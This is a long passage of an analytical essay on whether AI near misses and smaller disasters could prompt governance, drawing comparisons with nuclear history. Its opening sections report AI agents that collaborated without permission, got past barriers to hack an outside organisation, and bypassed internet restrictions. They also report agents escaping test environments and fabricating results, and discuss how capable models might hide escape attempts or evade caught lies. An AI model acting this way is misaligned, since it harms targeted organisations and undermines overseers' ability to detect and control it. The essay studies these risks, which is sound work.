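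Security specialists have a more familiar explanation. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on gaps in monitoring and governance and on the warnings OpenAI missed. On this view, a company ran dangerous software without adequate barriers or supervision, and the remedy is to improve both. OpenAI accepts part of each explanation. It concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment, meaning that the models pursued something other than what their developers intended, as much as a failure of security.

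The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also states that the guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. In the terms of the 2012 experiments, the report presents the incident as a disaster that effective safeguards could have prevented, while Cotra presents it as one that almost happened. OpenAI's claim may be true, but the guardrails were not protecting anyone in July. A company can also protect its customers this way and still lose control of models in its own laboratory, where the most capable ones appear first.

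Much would still have had to happen before humans permanently lost control. The agents would have needed to keep running when people tried to stop them, to obtain computers and money over a long period, and to have a goal that required both. The published accounts establish none of these things. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, and OpenAI contained them and investigated. "More than 50 per cent of the way" is Cotra's impression, and nobody has a way to measure that distance.

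The incident makes several earlier steps in a loss of control more believable. Agents worked together without permission, got past barriers, and attacked an outside organisation while their developer failed to recognise what was happening. Before July, a sceptic could say that such things happened only in thought experiments or contrived tests. The incident is most reasonably described as a serious security failure that exposed some of the conditions for loss of control. It was a near miss only in a weak sense, because too many further steps were missing for luck alone to explain why control was not lost.

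Counting more incidents would not settle the matter. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, from escaping test environments to making up results. Treating all 44 as near misses and applying the formula for nuclear war would give a 1/46 chance, or about 2 per cent, that the next would lead to catastrophe. That estimate would be meaningless, because an agent that makes up a result has not come close to taking over the world. Adding hundreds of such cases would lower the estimate without adding evidence about how likely a dangerous incident is to escalate.

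The record is probably incomplete as well. OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although the behaviour had begun much earlier. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hacking, to search it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected one. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI analysis often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning too readily.

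A sufficiently capable AI system might conceal a failed attempt to escape control, so the incidents closest to disaster could be missing from the list of near misses. Nuclear historians do not have this problem with a faulty satellite, which cannot deliberately conceal a fault.

### Pauses, promises and inquiries

The companies reacted within weeks. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These pauses were a real sacrifice in an industry where companies compete for leads of a few weeks. But each company decided for itself when to resume,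 and on 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collected experts' assessments of these commitments two days after the essay appeared. The summer's incidents made such an essay easier to write, but Amodei also wrote it because he believed that AI systems were starting to speed up their own development.

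Coordinating the pace is the harder part. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, points out that rivals may keep racing, even if all would be safer slowing down, because each fears the others will cheat. He compares the race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A close call might persuade both drivers to stop playing, but it might also convince one that the other will always swerve.

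On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also cancelled the October release of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) notes that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority. OpenAI responded more strongly to the September breach than to the larger July intrusion, perhaps because the earlier event had changed how it interpreted such incidents.

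Governments also responded to the incidents, mostly by asking for promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but can't be enforced in court. Four days earlier, the United States and China had announced that they would open a channel for discussing AI incidents, similar to the hotline of 1963. Chinese officials had also been warning about AI, according to *We're all going to die?*. The country's internet regulator raised the danger of models escaping their test environments, while its state security minister treated AI as a rival's technology rather than a shared danger, describing American AI as a threat to Chinese infrastructure.

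American investigators have opened at least two inquiries. Senator Josh Hawley is examining OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several AI companies. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the FTC inquiry started before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

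U.S. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that he believed the OpenAI incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies report such events voluntarily. He wants reporting to be mandatory and has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act. He has also asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, which would set up independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. These measures would do for AI some of what NASA's reporting system did for aviation, and they would burden developers much less than slowing down.

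In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", and the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk with industry witnesses. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast released on 9 October, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The American response so far supports their argument in one respect. Trump had found it easier to sign an accord with companies than to accept binding rules, and on the day he signed it he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

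### Whether the pressure will last

The September article in Foreign Affairs, as retold by Minval and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, argues that incidents like these are unlikely by themselves to create the sustained political pressure that durable oversight requires, because they are remote from most people's daily lives and have not yet caused large-scale damage. Gibbons's essay on nuclear analogies, which quotes the original, attributes it to two experts on the subject. Like Cooper, the article argues that the world must not wait for an AI Hiroshima.

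The article's claim concerns lasting pressure, so the quick response in August and September is only weak evidence against it. Within about ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, companies had paused training, rivals had endorsed the same essay, and two competing governments had agreed to talk about AI incidents. But most of those who reacted were executives and officials who follow AI closely. They did not need public fear to make them act, and nothing but their own judgement obliges them to continue.

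The Cuban missile crisis also suggests that it matters how remote a danger feels. In October 1962, ordinary people on several continents thought they might die that week. The Hugging Face intrusion disrupted almost nobody's daily life, and the people closest to being its victims were employees of a technology company, one of whom described the intruder as rather careful. METR's account of agents sacrificing themselves for one another is vivid, but many readers will find it strange before they find it threatening.

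Even intense fear fades. The Nation describes the nuclear close calls since 1945 as "too-readily-forgotten", though most involved weapons whose effects everyone understood. The agreements of 1963 lasted after the fear faded because governments had put them into a treaty and a permanent communications link while memories were fresh. As of early October 2026, the main American responses to the AI incidents were voluntary commitments, investigations that might produce no result and bills that had not become law. If Congress makes incident reporting compulsory, the requirement could survive a long period without alarming news. A company's promise to pause is more vulnerable, especially if each month without harm makes the last near miss look more like proof that the safeguards work.

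## Smaller AI disasters as warnings

A warning shot is a harmful AI event short of existential catastrophe that could lead people to prevent a worse one. Unlike a near miss, which may hurt nobody, a warning shot has victims, and those who survive could testify much as the hibakusha did after the atomic bombings. It can prevent extinction only if it happens early enough for people to respond and leads them to respond to the right danger.

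### Whether a warning would come first

A weak AI system that tries to obtain money or computing power against its developers' wishes will probably do so clumsily, which makes it easier to catch than a strong one. If capability grows gradually, people should see many failed attempts before any system could succeed, and a few of those attempts may do serious harm.

But warnings may become rarer as systems become more capable, even if nobody has solved the underlying problem. A more capable system can better predict which actions people will notice and stop, so it is less likely to try something that will fail. If developers also penalise a model whenever they catch it lying, it may learn not to lie or only to avoid the lies they catch, and they may be unable to tell which. They could then conclude from a fall in incidents that they had fixed the problem, or that earlier models misbehaved only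 because they were not clever enough. Models might even become able to recognise the usefulness of power at almost the same time as they become able to avoid getting caught, which would leave hardly any period of open misbehaviour.

*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to frontier AI development, makes the stronger claim that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give no warning shots because it would not make a move that people could still defeat. Any warning would have to come from a much weaker system. Harm would not necessarily grow in proportion to capability, and an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

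These arguments apply to systems that pursue power for themselves. Terrorists and criminals who misuse AI have no reason to wait until they can defeat everyone, and accidents happen without planning. Some AI disaster therefore seems likely to come before extinction, if extinction happens at all. People would learn the most about losing control of AI from a disaster caused by a power-seeking system, but that kind might never happen on a small scale.

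### How much time a warning would leave

Suppose that smaller AI disasters occur at a rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average, and that a terminal disaster, which leaves no aftermath, has a rate of 0.02 a year. Governments need five years to respond to the first smaller disaster, and their response has a 30 per cent chance of being enough. These numbers are only for illustration, but they make it possible to calculate how often a warning would work:

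Chance that a warning works = w / (w + d) × e^(−dT) × r

Here w is the rate of smaller disasters, d the rate of terminal ones, T the number of years governments need to respond, and r the chance that their response is enough. The first part, 0.2 divided by 0.22, gives a 91 per cent chance that a smaller disaster comes first. The second part, the chance of then getting through five years without a terminal disaster, is about 90 per cent. Multiplying these by r, which is 30 per cent, gives about 25 per cent.

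The table shows what happens if the terminal disaster is more likely, or becomes more likely over time.

| Yearly rate of terminal disaster | A warning comes first | If so, five years remain | The warning comes first, leaves time and works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% throughout | 91% | 90% | 25% |
| 5% throughout | 80% | 78% | 19% |
| 10% throughout | 67% | 61% | 12% |
| 20% throughout | 50% | 37% | 6% |
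| 2% at first, doubling every two years | 71% | 48% | 10% |

The last row may be the most realistic for AI because capabilities are increasing quickly. A smaller disaster still comes first in most cases, which would seem lucky to people who looked only at the order of events. But more than half of the time, the terminal disaster arrives while governments are still working on their response.

The calculation counts only the first warning. If every smaller disaster gave governments an independent 30 per cent chance of getting the response right, the figure in the first row would rise from 25 to 68 per cent. But whatever stopped them after one disaster, such as rivalry with another country, would probably remain after the next. The calculation also assumes that smaller disasters do not bring the terminal one closer, but a severe pandemic, for example, could occupy governments for years without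 slowing AI companies much.

### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and political attention to a problem. Political scientists have studied these events for decades, mostly to explain why governments ignore a problem for years and then act within months.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that problems, policy proposals and political conditions usually develop separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for years while few politicians take an interest in the problem it is meant to solve. Occasionally all three come together in what Kingdon called a policy window, and advocates hurry to present their proposals as solutions to the problem that has suddenly drawn attention. A disaster can open such a window, usually briefly, so proposals that are already written have a large advantage, even if they fit the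 disaster badly.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studied the effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, concentrates harm on a place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. The event must also be harmful or reveal the possibility of greater harm later, as a warning shot is supposed to do.

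Birkland's cases led to very different results. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, but it passed a law within about 17 months of the Exxon Valdez tanker spill off Alaska in March 1989. Hurricanes have often done far more damage to people and property, but no comparable group of experts and campaigners was pressing for prevention, so Congress mostly debated relief for the victims.

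An AI disaster that struck suddenly could meet Birkland's definition, but a gradual loss of human influence could not.

### Chernobyl, the financial crisis and COVID-19

Chatham House published advice on how to respond to an AI Hiroshima four months before its magazine published Yvette Cooper's warning against waiting for one. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that rapid progress on binding international rules for AI may become possible only when governments and companies can no longer ignore the consequences of doing nothing. The United States and China are competing, international institutions lack the power to enforce rules, and private investment is far larger than regulators' budgets. A crisis could temporarily weaken these obstacles.

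One cited precedent is Chernobyl. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the nuclear power station in Ukraine, but the Soviet government did not announce it until two days later, after the fallout had set off alarms at a Swedish plant. In September, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One requires governments to tell other countries quickly about an accident whose radiation could cross borders, and the other covers helping each other in an emergency. Negotiators could start from guidelines on both subjects that the agency had published shortly before the accident. In 1994 governments added the Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which they accept general safety duties and review one another's reports.

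These conventions were valuable, but they covered warnings, help and reports, and none required a country to give up nuclear power. Ukraine kept running a reactor at Chernobyl until December 2000.

In response to the global financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board to monitor risks to the whole financial system and agreed on the Basel III standards, which make banks hold more capital against losses. Wilkinson and colleagues say these reforms succeeded because all the major economies were in trouble at once, experts understood how the losses had spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act quickly. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

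Their next case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked people out of their computers and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day, and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A security researcher stopped its spread that evening by buying a web domain. Britain afterwards centralised its response to cyberattacks. Internationally, WannaCry helped make clear that hospitals should be off limits to such attacks, but changed little else, because no institution had the authority or a plan.

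COVID-19 had the scale and urgency that the others lacked. Estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Yet governments mostly improvised their own responses and competed for vaccines, and the international agreement they later adopted leaves important commitments non-binding. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to weak institutions, distrust of experts, disputes over the origin of the virus, and how easily governments could blame one another.

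They conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if its cause is undeniable, it hurts all the major powers about equally, and it happens in a field that already has trusted experts and working institutions. They leave out the number of deaths, and COVID-19 is a strong reason to do so.

Three case studies and a few shorter examples cannot establish a general law. In the two clearest successes, after Chernobyl and the financial crisis, governments were trying to make nuclear power and banking safe enough to continue. That aim would not help with extinction-level AI, where a ban on dangerous systems would require companies and states to stop doing something they valued. Wilkinson and colleagues also deliberately leave open what good AI governance would be, so the crisis they hope to use well might lead to strict rules for AI in finance and none for superintelligence.

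### What people might conclude from an AI disaster

People could respond vigorously to a disaster and still do nothing about the risk of extinction. To reduce that risk, they would have to notice the harm, realise that AI had helped to cause it, and conclude that the world needs less powerful AI, or at least slower progress. They could instead ask for better defences, many of which would use AI.

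A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would get attention, but its cause might stay uncertain. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and even the geographic origin of the 1918 influenza is unsettled. Proving that a person had made a virus would not prove that AI had contributed anything important. An AI company might find incriminating conversations in its records, unless it had deleted them or the attacker had spread the work over several accounts and models. Someone using a freely downloadable model on their own computer could leave no record with any company. Even if the evidence were clear, people would want vaccines and early detection quickly, and AI might help with both.

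COVID-19 is also a discouraging precedent for prevention. Governments could have prepared for the next pandemic by stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring sewage for new diseases, and improving ventilation and air filtering in buildings. They have done surprisingly little of this, considering how many people died.

If Anyone Builds It draws a similar lesson from research that makes viruses more dangerous. It argues that even a small chance that a laboratory leak caused COVID-19 should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments, which few scientists perform and which have had little benefit. Yet in August 2025 such research continued largely unrestricted around the world. The United States barred federal funding for it only in July 2026, more than six years after the outbreak began, so the pandemic may have affected policy after a long delay.

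A cyberattack on power, water or fuel supplies would be easier to connect with AI, because attackers already use AI agents to do much of their work. The strength of the public reaction would probably depend on how much the attack disrupted people's lives. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside cybersecurity remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, reached only its billing systems, but the company shut the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved.

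People would probably respond to an attack of this kind by demanding stronger defences. When Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of an operation, it argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defending against attacks. If a hostile state were responsible, the public would probably be angry at that state. Repeated attacks might eventually convince people that AI defences were not working, but if the attacks increased slowly, people could also get used to the damage.

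Military uses of AI are even less likely to lead to restraint, because the armed forces that see them most closely also benefit from them. About 80,000 American personnel use Maven, a system that helps find targets in images and other data. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned vehicles and drones. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 per cent, and many citizens who hear that would want their own army to have them, even though film of armed machines confronting people is frightening. Robots used against a crowd of protesters in a wealthy democracy might cause a stronger reaction, but people might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than the companies developing general AI.

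A company could present a smaller AI disaster as an argument for its next model. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical terrorist who tricks an AI system into helping with a biological weapon. The developers might answer that the system was too stupid to see through the trick, and that they should build a cleverer one. A cleverer system might indeed see through the trick, while also making a loss of control more likely.

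### Rivals in a race

Even leaders who drew the right conclusion might be unable to act on it alone. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that a warning shot by itself would not slow a race to build artificial general intelligence. Two players, such as the United States and China, each compare what they would get by deploying it first with what they would get if the other did:

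Going first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Going second = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of a system that works as intended, and π is the probability that it does. D is each player's loss from a global catastrophe, I is the cost of building the system, and S is the share of its value that goes to the loser. Tan assumes that S is close to zero, because the winner would dominate the loser economically and militarily.

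The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because a system that escapes control would ruin both players no matter who deployed it. This loss therefore cancels out when a player subtracts one line from the other. For example, let V be 100, π 80 per cent, D 500, I 10 and S zero. Going first is then worth −30 and going second −100, so going first is better by 70. If both players conclude from a warning shot that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, the payoffs fall to −130 and −200, and the difference is still 70.

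The result is worse if each side thinks its own engineers are more careful than its rival's. Suppose a player believes that its own system has an 80 per cent chance of working as intended and its rival's only 60 per cent. Going first is better by 170 before the warning and by 270 after it, because the warning makes the player more afraid of what the rival might release. A warning shot can therefore make the people who take it most seriously race faster.

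Tan thinks a warning would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs. Governments could require each developer to deposit a large sum, which it would forfeit if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be made in advance because a fine collected after extinction would deter nobody. Governments could also guarantee the loser a share of the benefits. With the first set of numbers, a share of about 44 per cent would eliminate the advantage of going first.

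The model leaves out the best outcome for both players, in which neither deploys an unsafe system. In the example, each would then get zero rather than −30. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, this restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the benefit of winning. Tan replies that their model describes players who have not yet started racing. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether each player expects its rival to go ahead regardless. A disaster that both players had seen, and that each knew the other had seen, might change that expectation.

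Tan also treats a warning mainly as evidence of how bad a catastrophe would be, but it may be better evidence of how likely one is. If the warning cuts both players' confidence in the technology from 80 to 40 per cent, the advantage of going first falls from 70 to 30, and it disappears only when their confidence falls to 10 per cent. On this reading, a warning could slow the race, but it would have to convince both sides that they would almost certainly fail to control what they built.

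The AI companies that paused some of their training after the incidents of 2026 did not behave quite like Tan's players, but the pauses lasted only weeks, and building a safe system would probably take much longer.

### Whether safety work postpones failure

If small disasters can lead people to prevent large ones, preventing the small ones may make a large one more likely. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, illustrate this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her from eventually falling, so giving it to her may mean that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

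They apply the same reasoning to AI, where they count as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

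Cappelen and colleagues pose a puzzle in which a chain of plausible steps leads to the conclusion that people should not make AI safer. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, so they ask those who work on safety to decide which premise to reject.

An optimist can reject the first by saying that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safety measure depends on fallible people, rules and switches, which puts a practical limit on its reliability. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, while causing damage requires none. More capable AI could help with safety, but if its ability to protect and its ability to harm grow together, the ability to harm will sometimes get ahead by chance, and later lapses will be worse.

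Others accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, as a net would limit the climber's injuries. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nets depend on the same fallible people, and that nobody can undo a death. They concede that some measures make a fall both less likely and less harmful, like handles fixed to the rock that the climber can also grab on her way down. With measures like these, she would not necessarily be hurt more by falling from higher up.

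The reply most relevant to warning shots is that people learn from failure. A climber may learn more from a broken ankle than from a bruise, and a later, more serious AI failure might likewise prevent others. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb, and that people may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. But they admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks the serious fall would end climbing for good, though they call this view somewhat naive.

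Another of their examples shows why it is a mistake to consider only the first failure. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack will then be much larger. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but note that the case changes if losing the village would lead the town to protect itself. Their argument, like the hope for warning shots, therefore depends on how people would respond to the smaller disaster.

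Suppose, in the earlier rough calculation, that safety work cuts the rate of smaller disasters from 0.2 to 0.05 a year but leaves the rate of terminal disasters unchanged. The chance that a warning comes first, leaves time and works falls from 25 to about 19 per cent. That is a real loss, but the work also prevents three-quarters of the smaller disasters. If it halves the terminal rate as well, the chance of such a warning is about 24 per cent, and extinction is half as likely in any given year.

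The argument is therefore strongest against work that makes AI systems behave well enough to sell but doesn't reduce the risk of losing control of them, and it has little force against work that also reduces that risk. It also gives no reason to keep building more powerful AI, and Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as one policy that might follow from it.

### Hoping for a disaster and preparing for one

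A disaster would kill or injure people who never agreed to serve as a lesson, which is a moral objection to hoping for one, even for someone who thinks nothing else will persuade governments. Even the smallest failure under Cappelen and colleagues' definition would kill 10,000 people. The hibakusha's testimony may have helped to prevent nuclear war, but that does not mean anyone should have hoped for the bombing of Hiroshima.

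A more careful version of the hope is that if an AI disaster is going to happen anyway, it happens early, while systems are weak and people can still recover. This hope seems reasonable, and a person can hold it while doing everything possible to prevent the disaster. It becomes dangerous when it affects what people do. A researcher who expects some good to come from an accident has a reason to delay reporting a flaw, and if the public suspected this, it would have a reason to ignore the researcher's warnings.

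More small disasters would not help much. In the example with constant rates, doubling their frequency raises the chance that a warning works from 25 to only 26 per cent, because a small disaster was already likely to come before the terminal one. Doubling the chance that the response is enough instead raises the chance that a warning works to 49 per cent. If the terminal risk doubles every two years rather than staying constant, cutting the response time from five years to one roughly doubles the chance of success, from 10 to 20 per cent. Governments can improve the quality and speed of their response without anyone being harmed.

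Wilkinson and colleagues stress that they do not consider crises desirable, but they recommend drafting treaties in advance that governments can adapt to the crisis that occurs. They cite a 2016 international agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led draft had been ready for years before governments would accept it. For AI, they also want governments to agree beforehand on which risks are unacceptable, give public AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and set up private channels between rival states. Developers and governments would need tested procedures for shutting a model down.

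Most of these preparations would be useful in any AI crisis, but preventing extinction requires a more specific plan. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne consider several ways humanity might survive the development of AI. In one, people ban systems powerful enough to destroy humanity. Anyone relying on this should be ready to use AI accidents to win support for the ban. Someone would have to draft the ban before the accident, and officials in several countries would already have to understand why it should cover systems more powerful than the one that failed.

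If Anyone Builds It gives an uncomfortable precedent for stretching the response to a disaster beyond its cause. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which a group based mainly in Afghanistan had organised, the United States also overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some American officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians could similarly use a disaster caused by a fairly simple AI system to stop the race to superintelligence. But the example also shows how a prepared group can lead a frightened country into a mistake, so advocates of a ban would have to show that their proposal addresses a real danger and does not merely exploit public fear.

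If Anyone Builds It advises against "praying for a minor catastrophe that wakes people up" and calls for governments to halt frontier development without waiting for one. Preparing for a disaster is compatible with this, since a government can adopt a finished treaty before any disaster happens. But officials may treat these preparations as a reason to put off the decision. AI companies can prepare too, and they have more money than most campaigners and a product to offer. Within days of an AI-assisted pandemic, they could propose a more powerful model to fight the next one.

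## Demonstrations, simulations and substitute witnesses

A proxy is something, such as a test, a laboratory demonstration, a simulation or a film, shown in place of a real catastrophe. If a proxy could convince people as well as a disaster does, nobody would have to be hurt first. The physicists who built the atomic bomb argued about this in the summer of 1945, before the public knew the bomb existed.

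### The proposal to demonstrate the bomb

On 11 June 1945 seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on the American bomb, completed a secret memorandum for the government, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that the United States could not keep its lead in nuclear weapons for more than a few years, because Soviet scientists understood the basic physics and their country was too large to have no uranium. They also argued that a bigger American stockpile would not protect American cities from a surprise attack. The remaining option was an international agreement, and they thought the only obstacle was a lack of trust.

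A surprise attack on a Japanese city would destroy that trust, because other countries would see that the United States had secretly built an indiscriminate weapon and used it. The scientists proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead, in front of representatives of all the United Nations, then the name for the countries allied against Germany and Japan. The United States could then offer to renounce the weapon if others joined in controlling it. The demonstration would also show American restraint, because the United States could have used the weapon in the war and had not.

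Franck and his colleagues also warned that, without an agreement, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, because other governments would then know that the bomb worked. They argued that if American leaders did not expect an agreement, they would do better not to demonstrate the bomb and to keep their rivals uncertain.

Four senior physicists who advised the government rejected the proposal five days later. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". The government's committee on the bomb agreed on 21 June, according to a history published by OSTI, an office of the US energy department.

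Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* that the Chicago scientists wanted to show the bomb to America's allies to prepare for arms control, while the panel considered whether showing it to Japan would end the war. A demonstration might have failed to end the war and still helped with arms control. The panel mentioned the hope of outlawing the bomb, but it sided with colleagues who thought that military use would improve the prospects for peace, and it gave little explanation.

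It would have been hard to arrange a demonstration that convinced even the Japanese government. Von Hippel and Yoshida consider a night-time explosion over Tokyo Bay. The fireball would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness in about eight seconds, so few officials would have seen it, and the explosion would have left no lasting evidence. A bomb dropped on a forest near Tokyo would have felled and burned trees across an area three kilometres wide, which officials could have inspected afterwards. But Japanese military leaders had a strong reason to dismiss such evidence, and burnt trees would have been easier to dismiss than the destruction of Hiroshima, which they played down. They reportedly told the cabinet that the bomb might have been conventional, and they advised the public that a white cloth would protect against the flash.

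Some scientists wanted the bomb used on a city partly because they thought nothing else would convince the world. Arthur Compton, one of the four advisers, forwarded the Chicago memorandum with a critical note. He wrote that if the bomb was not used in the present war, the world would have "no adequate warning" of what to expect in the next one, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Literary Hub's *From Triumph to Terror* reports that James Conant, the president of Harvard and a government adviser, had the same main argument for using the bomb in combat: its strength had to be proved to the world.

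The physicist Edward Teller took the same view in a letter to Leo Szilard, who had helped write the Chicago memorandum and was seeking support against using the bomb on Japan. Teller (1945) wrote in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* that survival depended on getting the facts to the public and convincing everybody that another war would be fatal. He thought "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for that purpose. Teller later said that he had taken Szilard's idea of a demonstration to Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the laboratory that designed the bomb, and regretted accepting Oppenheimer's refusal, but in the 1945 letter he gave reasons of his own.

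Before the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Compton, Conant and Teller held something close to the premise that a norm needs victims. Nobody can test whether they were right. Von Hippel and Yoshida think that a demonstration followed by non-use would perhaps have created a weaker taboo than the horror of the bombings did. They also doubt that it would have prevented the arms race, which the bombings did not prevent either. Teller's option of convincing people through actual use does not exist for extinction, because nobody would survive to be convinced.

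### The tests at Bikini

The United States eventually exploded atomic bombs in front of an international audience. In July 1946 it set off two at Bikini Atoll, the first in the air and the second under water, among a fleet of old and captured warships. The stated purpose of Operation Crossroads was to find out what the bomb did to ships. Delgado argues in *The Significance of the Sunken Vessels of Operation Crossroads* that its main value was in showing Americans that the navy was useful and showing everyone else American power. Ten countries sent 21 observers, two of whom were from the Soviet Union according to the National Security Archive. More than a hundred American reporters came to the first test.

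Time's *Test for Mankind* describes people around the world listening on their radios for a metronome on one of the target ships. The sound would cut out when the bomb destroyed the microphone, but most listeners heard static. The bomb missed its aiming point, sank two ships outright and left most of the fleet afloat. Simon Alexandrov, a Soviet observer, shrugged and said "Not so much" as he pointed at the cloud.

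William Laurence, a New York Times reporter who had seen the bombing of Nagasaki, wrote that the awe people felt before the Bikini tests had largely given way to relief. They had heard that one bomb would sink the whole fleet and that everyone taking part would die. When neither happened, they were eager to believe that the bomb was just another weapon. The military encouraged this belief by joking about people who had expected the atoll to disappear, but its secret analysis found that many of the ships still afloat would have been unable to move, with their crews dead or dying of radiation. The second explosion drew a smaller radio audience than its organisers had hoped for, and a participant writing in *Operation Crossroads* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1946) thought that the bomb had become "a pretty dead story".

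Surveys from the same summer suggest that Laurence exaggerated. Eberhart (1947) reported on interviews with Americans in June and August 1946, before and after the tests. Many people were surprised that more ships had not sunk, but they still thought the bomb was in a class of its own. Yet half said they were not worried about it at all, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

Their reasons are more useful than the percentages to anyone planning a demonstration. Only one in seven of those who weren't worried said the bomb posed no threat. Most accepted the danger but said they could do nothing about it, that they had their own affairs to think about, or, in one person's words, "I let the government worry about it." Many also said other countries would soon have the bomb while arguing that the United States should keep it secret. Another explosion would have added little to what these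 people already believed. They lacked a reason to connect those beliefs with anything they might do.

People became afraid later, when they learned of contamination that the organisers had not meant to show. The underwater explosion drenched the ships in radioactive water that crews could not wash off, and over the next few years the navy had to sink most of the ships that had survived the blasts. The news leaked out slowly. In 1947 Life magazine published photographs of the damaged organs of test animals, and a year later David Bradley, who had served at Bikini, published a widely read book about the contamination. The historian Paul Boyer, whom Delgado quotes, concluded that Bikini did more than Hiroshima and Nagasaki to make Americans aware of radioactivity.

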